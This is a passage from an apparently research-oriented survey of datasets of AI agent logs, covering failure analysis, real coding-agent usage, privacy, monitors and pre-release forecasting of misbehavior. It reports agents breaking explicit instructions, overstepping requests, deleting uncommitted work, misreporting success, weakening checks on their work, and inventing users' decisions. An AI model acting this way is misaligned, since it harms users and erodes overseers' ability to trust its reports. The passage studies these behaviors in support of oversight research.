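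The 79 measures were reduced to six traits. A "planful" model, for example, writes what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Some of the trait names are misleading. A model counts as "responsible" for using words such as "we", "you" and "please", whether or not it follows rules.

Models that planned more succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.38. The paper concludes that planning directly helps, but the correlation is weak evidence of cause because newer models also plan more and have probably improved in other ways. The recordings contained information that a questionnaire would miss. How energetic a model's language was had almost no correlation (0.07) with how extraverted the model rated itself.

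GPT-OSS-120B's labels are the weakest part of the study. One person labeled 56 steps from eight runs, and overall agreement with the model was low (kappa = 0.30). The model labeled 22 steps as planning, twice as many as the person did. If the model's errors are consistent, its labels can still distinguish between agents, but they may not measure what a person would call planning. The four traits based on word counts don't have this problem.

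Differences in what the logs contain may also distort the comparison. The researchers included an agent's reasoning wherever the log had it, so a model whose developer hides its reasoning would seem to plan less. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness. Adjusting for task and harness would not correct for hidden reasoning.

### Finding where a run went wrong

Rahman and colleagues studied failure in more detail, using recordings of 565 software runs and 1,851 terminal runs from existing collections. These runs involved five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The researchers produced another 102 runs by giving eight models bioinformatics tasks. The longest runs had about 200 steps.

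Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. To count as a mistake, a step had to be a decision that changes something, be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and lead away from a solution. In the expenses example, opening last year's travel policy would not count, but rejecting a claim because of it would. The annotators agreed well on which step was the first mistake (kappa of 0.73), and a third person settled most disagreements.

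Not every failure has such a turning point. In 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed, the annotators found no single decisive mistake.

Two language models then sorted the mistakes into types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but about two-thirds of these actions followed from an earlier error. Reasoning and planning errors were more common among first mistakes, at 46%. The two models agreed reasonably well on ten broad families of mistake (0.66) but poorly on the 88 detailed categories (0.30), so only the broad pattern is reliable.

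The researchers also gave six leading models 1,423 of the recordings and asked them to find the first mistake in each. The table also includes F1, which combines the share of failed runs a model catches with the share of the runs it flags that did fail.

| | Software | Terminal | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the full collection | 28 | 33 | 10 |
| First mistake found exactly, worst to best model | 7–27% | 23–32% | 37–63% |
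| Found to within three steps | 17–49% | 40–54% | 76–84% |
| Best F1 for detecting failed runs | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| F1 from calling every run a failure | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

The models located mistakes much more accurately than chance, which would be about 4% for a random guess in a 28-step run. But even the best model missed the exact step in most software and terminal runs. The models' higher scores in bioinformatics may be partly due to the shorter runs. The bioinformatics annotators could also see suggestions from language models, which may have brought their labels closer to the models' answers.

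Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is easier than locating the mistake. The F1 scores seem to support this, but on software and terminal work the best model did only slightly better than a monitor that called every run a failure. The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs.

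The researchers used 1,904 labeled recordings to train Scout, a model small enough for many university groups to run. Given several finished attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, Scout chose a successful one 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single attempt succeeded 81.8% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's selections improved on a single attempt by only 2.4 percentage points, possibly because most of its training recordings came from terminal work.

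Monitors for misconduct need recordings in which agents misbehave. METR's MALT, which supplied 7,179 of the compilation's recordings, covers behavior that threatens the integrity of tests, some of it spontaneous and some prompted.

### Recordings made to train agents

Developers also publish recordings they produced as training data. *Safactory* presents SATraj-OS, a set of 10,496 recordings of agents using a desktop computer, averaging 15 steps each. Some tasks involve ordinary work in programs such as LibreOffice, while others contain hazards such as phishing pages and malicious scripts. The recordings include screenshots and outcomes.

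Training sets often have less variety than benchmark recordings because a single model, the teacher, produces every recording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the teacher, always in the same harness. The set's 2,852 recordings average 52.8 turns. When the same teacher attempted samples of tasks from nine other terminal training sets, the averages ranged from about 4 to 16 turns. This set's recordings are therefore useful for studying how DeepSeek V4 Pro handles long tasks, but not for learning which of its behaviors other models share.

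Developers also choose which runs to keep. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expand a small set of desktop demonstrations into many more, and use a verifier to enforce task completion. This makes sense for training, and WorkBorne's successful runs improved a Qwen model. But a set of only successful runs can't show how often an agent fails or what happens before a failure.

Zou and colleagues keep failed runs if they show useful diagnosis or recovery. They discard runs that consist mainly of repeated, ineffective actions, rely on leaked answers, or get around a task's rules. These and other checks removed 218 of 3,070 runs, or 7%. A researcher studying agents' conduct would most want to see the discarded runs. If the teacher model had cheated in 5% of its runs and the filter had caught every case, the published runs would contain no cheating.

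### Gaps in the logs

Some recordings are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues found 503 complete logs for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and 698 that contained only the last part of a run. A reader of an incomplete log might blame the agent for a late error that resulted from an earlier one in the missing part.

Images may be missing too. Zhao and colleagues replaced them with placeholders when they converted the recordings to a common format. This hardly matters for command-line work, but a desktop agent's log may record only the coordinates of a click, so without the screenshot a reader can't tell whether the agent clicked "Approve" or "Reject".

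Logs from OpenHands, one of the harnesses in the study of failures, omit the agent's reasoning. If an agent deletes a file, the log shows the command and its result, but a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent knew what the file was.

Recordings from different sources are also hard to combine. Some are lists of chat messages, while others store each tool call separately, and the same model may appear under several names. Zhao and colleagues converted them all to one format, in which each step contains one model response, any tool calls and their results. They left out 2,162 runs with several agents and 1,452 that branched, because these don't form a single sequence. Their sample therefore can't be used to study how cheating spreads within a team.

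Recordings also become dated. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which produced many of the runs in the study of failures, are more than a year old. Newer models may make different mistakes or recover from mistakes more often.

### What a different third step would have led to

Even a complete recording shows only one way a task could have gone. Suppose an agent is checking the claim for the September trip that the company has already paid for:

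1. It opens the claim.
2. It opens the receipts, which match the claim.
3. It searches the bank portal, finds the earlier payment and rejects the claim.

A second model might approve the claim at the third step instead. The expenses application might then warn about a duplicate, and the model might reverse its decision or ignore the warning. Or there might be no warning, and the company would pay twice. The recording contains none of these outcomes, because the first agent never approved the claim. A researcher can show the second model the first two steps and ask what it would do next, but can't use the recording to find out what would happen after that.

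This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose the second model has a 90% chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance that it is still following the recording would be 73% after three steps, but only about 5% after 28. After its first different action, the recording may describe a situation that the second model would not be in.

More recordings would only partly help. If the first model approved the claim in another run, that recording would show how the application responds, but only how the first model dealt with the response. Researchers could instead ask the second model for its next action at every recorded step, but each step would start from the first model's path, so the second model's errors could never accumulate.

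The same limit applies to monitors that intervene. A recording is enough to test whether a monitor can find a mistake or pick the best of several finished attempts. Rahman and colleagues also hope that a monitor could warn an agent during a run so that it can correct itself. A recording can show whether the warning would have come at the right moment, but testing whether the agent would have acted on it requires a new run.

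A new model can continue a recorded session if another model makes up the tool results, as in Lim and Neo's audits. A runnable environment can return real results instead. *Safactory* describes a system that saves the files and the agent's context at important points in a run. A tester could restore the state saved after the second step, for example, let another model choose the third, and see what happens without repeating the earlier steps. The tester would need the environment as well as the log, and would have to pay to run each new step.

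## Published logs of agents in real use

Usage logs contain real users' instructions, complaints and changes of mind, which recordings of benchmark runs lack. Researchers outside the AI companies had few such logs until 2026, when several large collections appeared, almost all of them from programming.

### Sessions that developers chose to share

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents in 707 public repositories. A repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves the transcript of each session alongside the code. When a developer commits a change (adds it to the history), Entire also records which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote. The researchers' software searches GitHub for these transcripts and downloads new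 ones, so the collection keeps growing.

The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls. The September version has 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user messages. Its sessions come from eight widely used agents, but about 69% are from Claude Code.

Developers asked the agent to explain existing code or behavior in 18% of messages and to write new code in 12%. The agent wrote nearly all of the committed code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%.

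In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it in 50.2% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3%. Interruptions, which the logs record directly, account for 4.5 percentage points of the 50.2%. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, identified the rest by reading each conversation and labeling every message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something didn't work, or no objection.

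To check the labels, two of the researchers separately labeled 90 messages and agreed 94% of the time on whether the user was objecting. They then settled on labels for 100 messages, and Qwen matched 79% of these. GPT-5.4 matched 83% but would have cost much more, because the model has to read the whole conversation before each message. The true share of objections could be as low as 25% if all of Qwen's errors were false alarms, or as high as 67% if they were all missed objections. The label "correction" also covers users who change their minds, such as by deciding to skip the tests, so the agent wasn't necessarily at fault in half of the turns.

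Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Developers deleted almost 30% before committing, and the agent or the developer overwrote the rest. In a check of 100 deleted passages, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. But this analysis covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to commits. It also seems to leave out sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, including any in which they discarded everything the agent wrote.

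In the first release, 44.3% of agents' code survived. The increase since then may reflect better agents, but different users or kinds of work could also explain part of it, because the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The sample has other biases. Developers who abandon an agent's work may never commit anything, in which case the transcript doesn't reach GitHub. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions were missing because they had failed completely. The users are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection has no private company code.

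### Sessions collected from public pages

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) identifies a source of logs that doesn't depend on developers saving their transcripts. On GitHub's cloud agent platform, a developer assigns a reported problem to an agent or writes a request. The agent works alone on GitHub's computers and usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project can accept or reject. If the repository is public, anyone can read the agent's log in the Agents tab.

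The researchers checked 1.86 million public repositories that at least ten users had bookmarked and found agent tasks in 40,565 of them. The logs run from May 11, 2025 to September 29, 2026 and cover 635,886 sessions with 28.5 million tool calls. They contain prompts, reasoning text, tool calls with their results, and token counts. Some sessions ended in an error or produced a pull request that the project never accepted.

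A "session" is one run in response to one request in AgentLogs, but a whole conversation in SWE-chat. AgentLogs groups its sessions into 363,624 tasks, which are closer to conversations, and by that count it is about 20 times as large as SWE-chat. But its tasks average fewer than two requests each, while a SWE-chat conversation averages about 13 messages. Its agents made about 46 tool calls per request, compared with about nine in SWE-chat. AgentLogs is therefore better for studying long stretches of unsupervised work, and SWE-chat is better for studying how people steer an agent.

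GitHub's own Copilot agent did 98.8% of the runs recorded in AgentLogs, so researchers can't learn much from the logs about how agents from different companies compare. Copilot can use models from several developers, but the model's name is missing from 25.3% of sessions.

Session records also often lack the project's instructions to agents or the discussion that led to the request. If a developer writes only "fix this", a reader may not be able to tell what "this" was. The missing text is sometimes elsewhere in the log, such as in the result of a tool call, but it can be hard to extract. About 11,000 sessions have no log entries.

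Changes to the platform can also look like changes in how people use agents. Between November 24 and December 8, 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were code review requests, which are rare in the rest of the data. Richards and colleagues think that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. Including them in monthly counts could make it look as though agents had suddenly become more popular.

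### Results without logs, and logs without content

Two other public datasets record only part of the agents' work. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 2025. For 33,596 of them, it includes the changed code, the reviewers' comments and a timeline. Researchers can see whether a project accepted an agent's work but not how the agent did it.

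In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of 4,265 conversations from the daily work of 43 developers. They removed everything the users typed and the text of all tool inputs and outputs to protect privacy. The remaining data are mostly timings, token counts and text lengths, which are useful for designing faster computer systems for agents but can't be used to tell whether an agent did what its user asked.

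| Dataset | Size | User's request | Agent's actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 conversations | Full text, with personal details removed | Tool calls and their results; some reasoning | Committed code, with the author of each line |
| AgentLogs | 363,624 tasks | Prompts, often without their context | Tool calls and their results; reasoning text | Linked pull requests |
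| AIDev | 932,791 pull requests | Linked problem reports for some | None | Accepted or not; code and reviews for 33,596 |
| TraceLab | 4,265 conversations | Length only | Timings and sizes | None |

Researchers can use these datasets together, although the records don't describe the same work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) used 557 SWE-chat sessions to study when agents read and write documentation, and 33,097 AIDev pull requests to study how often it changes. SWE-chat doesn't record whether a project accepted the agent's work, and AIDev doesn't record the agent's steps, so Gao and Chen couldn't trace how reading a document affected whether a project accepted a particular change.

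The logs in SWE-chat alone came in four formats, and the researchers had to write separate software for each. Some agents edit files through shell commands, so the edited file's name appears only inside the command. If the researchers had missed this, they would have wrongly concluded that one family of agents never edited documentation.

### Consent and privacy

The developers recorded in SWE-chat chose to install a logging tool and publish their transcripts, which isn't quite the same as agreeing to take part in research. Baumann and colleagues used only repositories whose licenses allow redistribution. They left out images and used software to remove names, e-mail addresses, passwords and access keys from the text. Stanford's ethics board judged the study exempt from full review.

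AgentLogs relies on a weaker form of permission. Richards and colleagues point out that the logs were already public and that GitHub's policies allow people to collect public data. But when developers use the cloud agent in a public repository, its logs become public too, and some developers may not realize this. The researchers kept only the username, account number and creation date from each user's profile. A username is often enough to identify someone, though, and the paper doesn't mention removing personal details or passwords from the prompts and tool results.

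Collecting the logs also lets anyone who downloads the dataset search 75 million log entries at once, instead of reading each project's Agents tab separately. If a developer later makes a repository private, people who downloaded the dataset will still have copies of its logs.

Some projects ask users to consent to sharing each session. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a tool that developers run after a session they want to donate. It removes file paths, usernames and secrets on the developer's own computer, then lets the developer review the rest before sending it. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) describes a feature that lets users upload their agents' logs unedited to the data-sharing site. This is easier, but users have to check for private information themselves.

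Asking permission more often gives people more control but probably makes the sample less typical. Developers may be reluctant to donate a session in which they lost their temper or the agent deleted their work. AgentLogs has far more of these failures because its logs were collected without asking. No collection method avoids this conflict entirely. Removing the text, as in TraceLab, reduces the risk to privacy but makes most questions about conduct impossible to answer.

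### How coding agents go against their users' wishes

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which an agent went against what a developer had asked for or intended. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files in the project folder. Many developers had published these files on GitHub with the rest of their code. *Programming by Chat* (2026) had already used such files to study how 899 developers work with agents in code editors.

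The researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. It then checked its own list and discarded almost half of the entries, often because the developer had shown no dissatisfaction or the log didn't contain enough evidence. This left 16,118 episodes. Two people examined 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

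GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes into seven main forms, which the researchers had developed by reading samples. Its labels matched those of human experts 84% of the time. An episode can have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
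| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran faulty commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In one episode, a developer asked for a minimal change to let a database column contain empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, or reported that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't.

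These percentages are shares of episodes, so they don't show how often a developer can expect trouble. On the command line, Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 user messages. More than two-thirds of those sessions came from SWE-chat, whose researchers had found objections in 41% of turns in the same release. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one episode can include several complaints and Tang and colleagues dropped any case without clear evidence. A quoted rate of conflict between users and agents therefore needs a definition of conflict.

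In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a program so that it no longer ran. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet committed.

The researchers also report that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution ended only after the developer objected. The study counted only episodes in which a developer had objected, so it excludes any mistake that an agent noticed and repaired before the developer said anything. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely correct themselves.

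Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, but the share of episodes in which agents broke explicit instructions or misreported their work rose. The share with broken instructions rose both in code editors and on the command line. The rise in misreporting is not statistically significant in either setting alone, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common.

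Tang and colleagues published their labels and basic facts about every session, but not the conversations. They included quotations only from projects whose licenses clearly permit them. Other researchers can reproduce the statistics, but they would have to collect the SpecStory files again to read most of the conversations.

### What real use can reveal

Usage logs show how often something happens in ordinary use. In TraceLab, half of the conversations had 25 tool calls or fewer, but the average was 101 and the longest 1% had more than 1,400. A benchmark whose tasks all take about 300 calls would miss both the many short jobs and the few extremely long ones.

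Logs can also show how often agents misbehave. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined about 5,000 SWE-chat sessions and a smaller number from Transluce's own staff. A language model searched the sessions for agents that seriously overstated their success or weakened checks on their work without permission, and a second model challenged the serious cases. Each behavior appeared in about 2% of the SWE-chat sessions but in almost none of the staff sessions. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent invented sixteen decisions and recorded them as the user's.

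The difference between the two groups shows that a natural rate depends on the users, tasks and agents involved. A company can't assume that its own staff will see the 2% rate from SWE-chat, but that rate is evidence that the behavior occurs in ordinary work without a researcher setting up a temptation.

Real users also do things that test designers might not think to simulate. In SWE-chat, users often interrupted an agent just as it finished planning and was about to start work. The tool call that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of all calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. One user asked for a change to a text file, stopped the agent when it started installing software, and repeated the request word for word.

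Logs also show how people and agents recover from failure. An agent may try another command after an error message, or a user may explain the same thing three times and then do the work themselves. Tang and colleagues found that agents corrected about a fifth of the faulty commands whose resolution was visible without help, probably because an error message immediately reveals such mistakes. AgentLogs should allow larger studies of recovery because it includes runs that never recovered.

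### What it can't settle

Logs are much less useful for finding causes. In SWE-chat, commits in which the agent wrote practically all the code introduced 3.8 times as many possible security faults per line as commits written by people. Using an agent may cause more faults, but developers may also give agents different kinds of work, or use them when they care less about security. A third of all the faults were of a single type, involving how projects refer to outside software.

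A larger share of agent code also survived in those sessions, 65% compared with 56% when people and agents both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean the agent's code was better or that the developers looked at it less closely. A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly assigning similar tasks to the two ways of working.

A log doesn't reliably show why an agent acted, either. Gao and Chen planned to label the purpose of each visit to a document but gave up, because opening a file looks the same whatever the reason. Tang and colleagues did label causes, but the most common, at 36%, was that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction, which mostly restates what happened. They couldn't determine a cause for another 27% of episodes.

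Comparing models is difficult because each model gets different users and tasks. For this reason, Transluce warns readers not to compare its rates between models. A developer might save the hardest problems for the strongest model, which could then seem to fail more often. In the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, Claude models also produced 95% of the replies for which the model was recorded, leaving few replies from other models for comparison.

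*RealClawBench* (2026) turns logs of real sessions with OpenClaw, an agent for developers, into repeatable tasks. Each task has a self-contained instruction, a cleaned set of starting files and a verifier. The benchmark keeps a session only if the user's intention is clear, the files can be rebuilt and a program can check the result, so the tasks leave out users' vague and open-ended requests.

Even large collections contain few examples of rare harms. The 11 episodes of lasting damage are about one per 1,900 sessions. A sample of 557 sessions, the size used in the study of documentation, would have only about a 26% chance of containing at least one. At the same rate per task, AgentLogs would contain about 190, although its agents work in temporary environments, where they can do less damage.

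Finding these cases is also difficult because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of logs. If a language model wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, it would raise about 20 false alarms in 20,574 sessions, more than the 11 cases that Tang and colleagues found. Their labels for the severity of damage matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so people would need to check each serious case before relying on the count.

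### Outside programming

No public log comparable to SWE-chat or AgentLogs seems to exist for browsing, office work, law, medicine or customer service. A small collection may have gone unnoticed, particularly in law or office work. Published studies in these fields mostly provide totals, synthetic substitutes or records of people instead of agents.

The closest public dataset comes from *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026). It contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks from people who agreed to share their use of two research tools. One tool finds papers and the other writes a short report with citations. Users asked for help with tasks such as designing experiments, interpreting results and drafting parts of papers. The researchers left out user identifiers and dropped queries that seemed to contain personal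 details, to make people harder to identify. The dataset is a good source of realistic requests. It also records which results users opened, but it is a poor source for studying agents' conduct because it omits the steps the tools took to produce an answer.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that searches patient records at Duke University's hospitals. In 11 months, 2,635 staff members gave it 80,465 tasks involving 37,002 patient records. Users had to accept that the hospital would log their activity to monitor safety and improve the product. The prompt and response logs are stored in a protected system for health information, and the paper reports statistics and a selection of prompts with identifying details removed.

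In customer service, *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) based its main results on queries from customers of the software company Observe.AI. The researchers could not share these queries because of contracts and privacy, so they released 200 synthetic queries from an invented account. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tested agents on real companies' procedures, but with simulated tools. It published cleaned templates in place of the confidential prompts.

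*PersonaTrail* (2026) has agents visit live websites on behalf of invented people. To check that the resulting browsing histories look natural, it compares them with 443,652 public records of human shopping sessions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a finding that people mostly use Perplexity's browser agent in knowledge-intensive occupations, but says there is limited evidence about which environments agents can access.

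Companies also know more about office work than they publish. OpenAI's Codex began as a coding agent and now handles other kinds of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyzes how people use it, but only through automated summaries, so even the researchers don't read the messages. Microsoft likewise published statistics on 13.5 million coding conversations without releasing the logs.

Programming has public logs mainly because many programmers already worked in public and could publish a transcript next to code that anyone could read. A lack of recording tools doesn't explain the difference between programming and other fields. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that open-source tools are more mature for recording agents' activity than for analyzing it.

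A log of the October expense claims would be much harder to publish, because it would contain many employees' private details. The accountant who gave the agent the task couldn't consent for them, and the company would probably also have to approve the release.

Coding logs may not be a good guide to what logs of agents doing other office work would show. Programmers can run tests, inspect each changed line and restore an earlier version, which helps them notice an agent's mistakes and object to them. An employee who gets the wrong reimbursement may notice weeks later, or not at all, and would complain to the finance department, so the agent's log wouldn't include the complaint.

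## What companies hold privately and what universities can afford

Companies that run coding agents record far more use than the public logs contain. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026, in which users made 95 million requests. AgentLogs, the public collection by Richards and colleagues, has about 636,000 requests from 17 months.

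### What companies publish about their logs

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, recorded times, token counts, the names of models and tools, and whether each call succeeded. They didn't collect prompts, code, replies or the content of tool calls, so the "sanitized traces" they plan to release can't include any of these. They found that half of the sessions lasted 4.2 minutes or less, that a tenth lasted about three hours or more, and that a tool failed in 9% of requests, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what the user wanted.

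Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used prompts, outputs and code snippets from Copilot users on individual plans to train AI models, unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. It may share the data with Microsoft but not with other model providers. Business and enterprise customers are exempt.

Other companies study their logs and publish only the findings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used the logs of 372 Google developers, sampled from more than 10,000 users of an internal coding assistant. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) gives statistics on 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming tools. About half of these sessions contain only one user message, and the average is about three. The average is about six in the Copilot sample and 13 in SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues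 built from volunteers' public projects. Some of this difference may come from how each tool divides work into sessions, but a researcher who relied on SWE-chat alone would probably overestimate how much back-and-forth is typical.

### Forecasting misbehavior from private conversations

A company can also use its logs as test material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a large random sample of users' conversations with GPT-5.2, delete the last answer in each, and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new one. A judge model then counts how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use these rates as a forecast, which they check after the release by running the same judge on GPT-5.4's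 real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate of a behavior was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to do arithmetic with its browser tool while presenting it as a search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

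The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. One was OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the existing test in seven. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no violations by any model and so predicted no change. In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, the simulation was right eight times and the existing test nine times.

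The other comparison, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the true rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. However, it came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. These categories matter most for deciding whether to release a model, but 11 categories from one release are not much evidence.

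The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, but improved the method and revised them afterward. No one on the team had looked at the real rates when it revised them.

Because the simulated conversations use real material, they rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test. However, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

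Even OpenAI's researchers worked with only part of the company's data. They studied ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and they excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The sample would therefore omit a conversation in which an accountant attached expense claims.

### Why tool results are hard to simulate

A researcher can regenerate a chat reply with little more than the conversation. But an agent's reply may depend on hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, websites and databases as they were at that moment, which researchers often can't fully recreate. An unreleased model connected to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

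Poor imitation of the environment already caused most of the largest errors in the chat study. Williams and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Since the users' requests were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the setup. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They mainly blame differences between their software and the live system, which they have since fixed.

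For agents, the researchers had a second language model make up the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent Codex. The model that made up the results could use four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the new agent made the same call;
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands;
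- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge then saw the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 redid work in this setup, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use.

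These findings are promising, but the conditions were favorable. The judge and the model that made up the results were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws typical of that model. The researchers also used only sessions for which they had the complete code. The original session helps less when the new agent takes a different path.

A university group could assemble some of these aids for public software. SWE-chat provides sessions linked to public code, and the tool calls in AgentLogs could serve as examples, but the group would lack any files the developers never published. Researchers would have nothing comparable for the October claims, because there is no public snapshot of a company's bank portal and mailbox.

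### Testing a public substitute

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the same method on public ones from WildChat. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply again, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in private traffic.

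Of the forecasts made from public data, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. That is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling. In the three-model version of the test that Williams and colleagues report, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. When forecasts based on WildChat were used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

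Outside researchers are also at a disadvantage because companies usually hide their models' full reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, the average error rose modestly when the judge couldn't see the reasoning, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but estimates of how often models hide their uncertainty became about three times worse.

The estimates were much worse for six categories that the researchers link to agentic work, including misreporting completed work and lying about tools. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of the difference, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Still, it makes sense that the estimates were worse for agentic categories, because WildChat's conversations are short and mostly involve no tools. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two messages from the user.

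The test doesn't show how well public data would predict misbehavior by agents. Even in those six categories, the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex. To find out, someone would have to repeat the comparison using public and private agent sessions. SWE-chat and AgentLogs could supply the public sessions, but only a company can supply the private ones.

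Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. A judge model checked replies by 15 models from four developers for any misconduct. Eleven of these models also had scores from the auditing tool Petri, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This is surprising, because Petri tests models with invented high-stakes temptations, while WildChat consists of everyday chats. Both methods may mostly measure how good a model is in general. If so, we can't infer much about rare and serious misconduct from their agreement.

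### What companies lack

Companies have plenty of raw records, but many have no finished tasks to share. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents for real users and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system already in use or on trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback or on comparing two versions with live users. Four of the other five built theirs from existing material, such as support tickets and logs.

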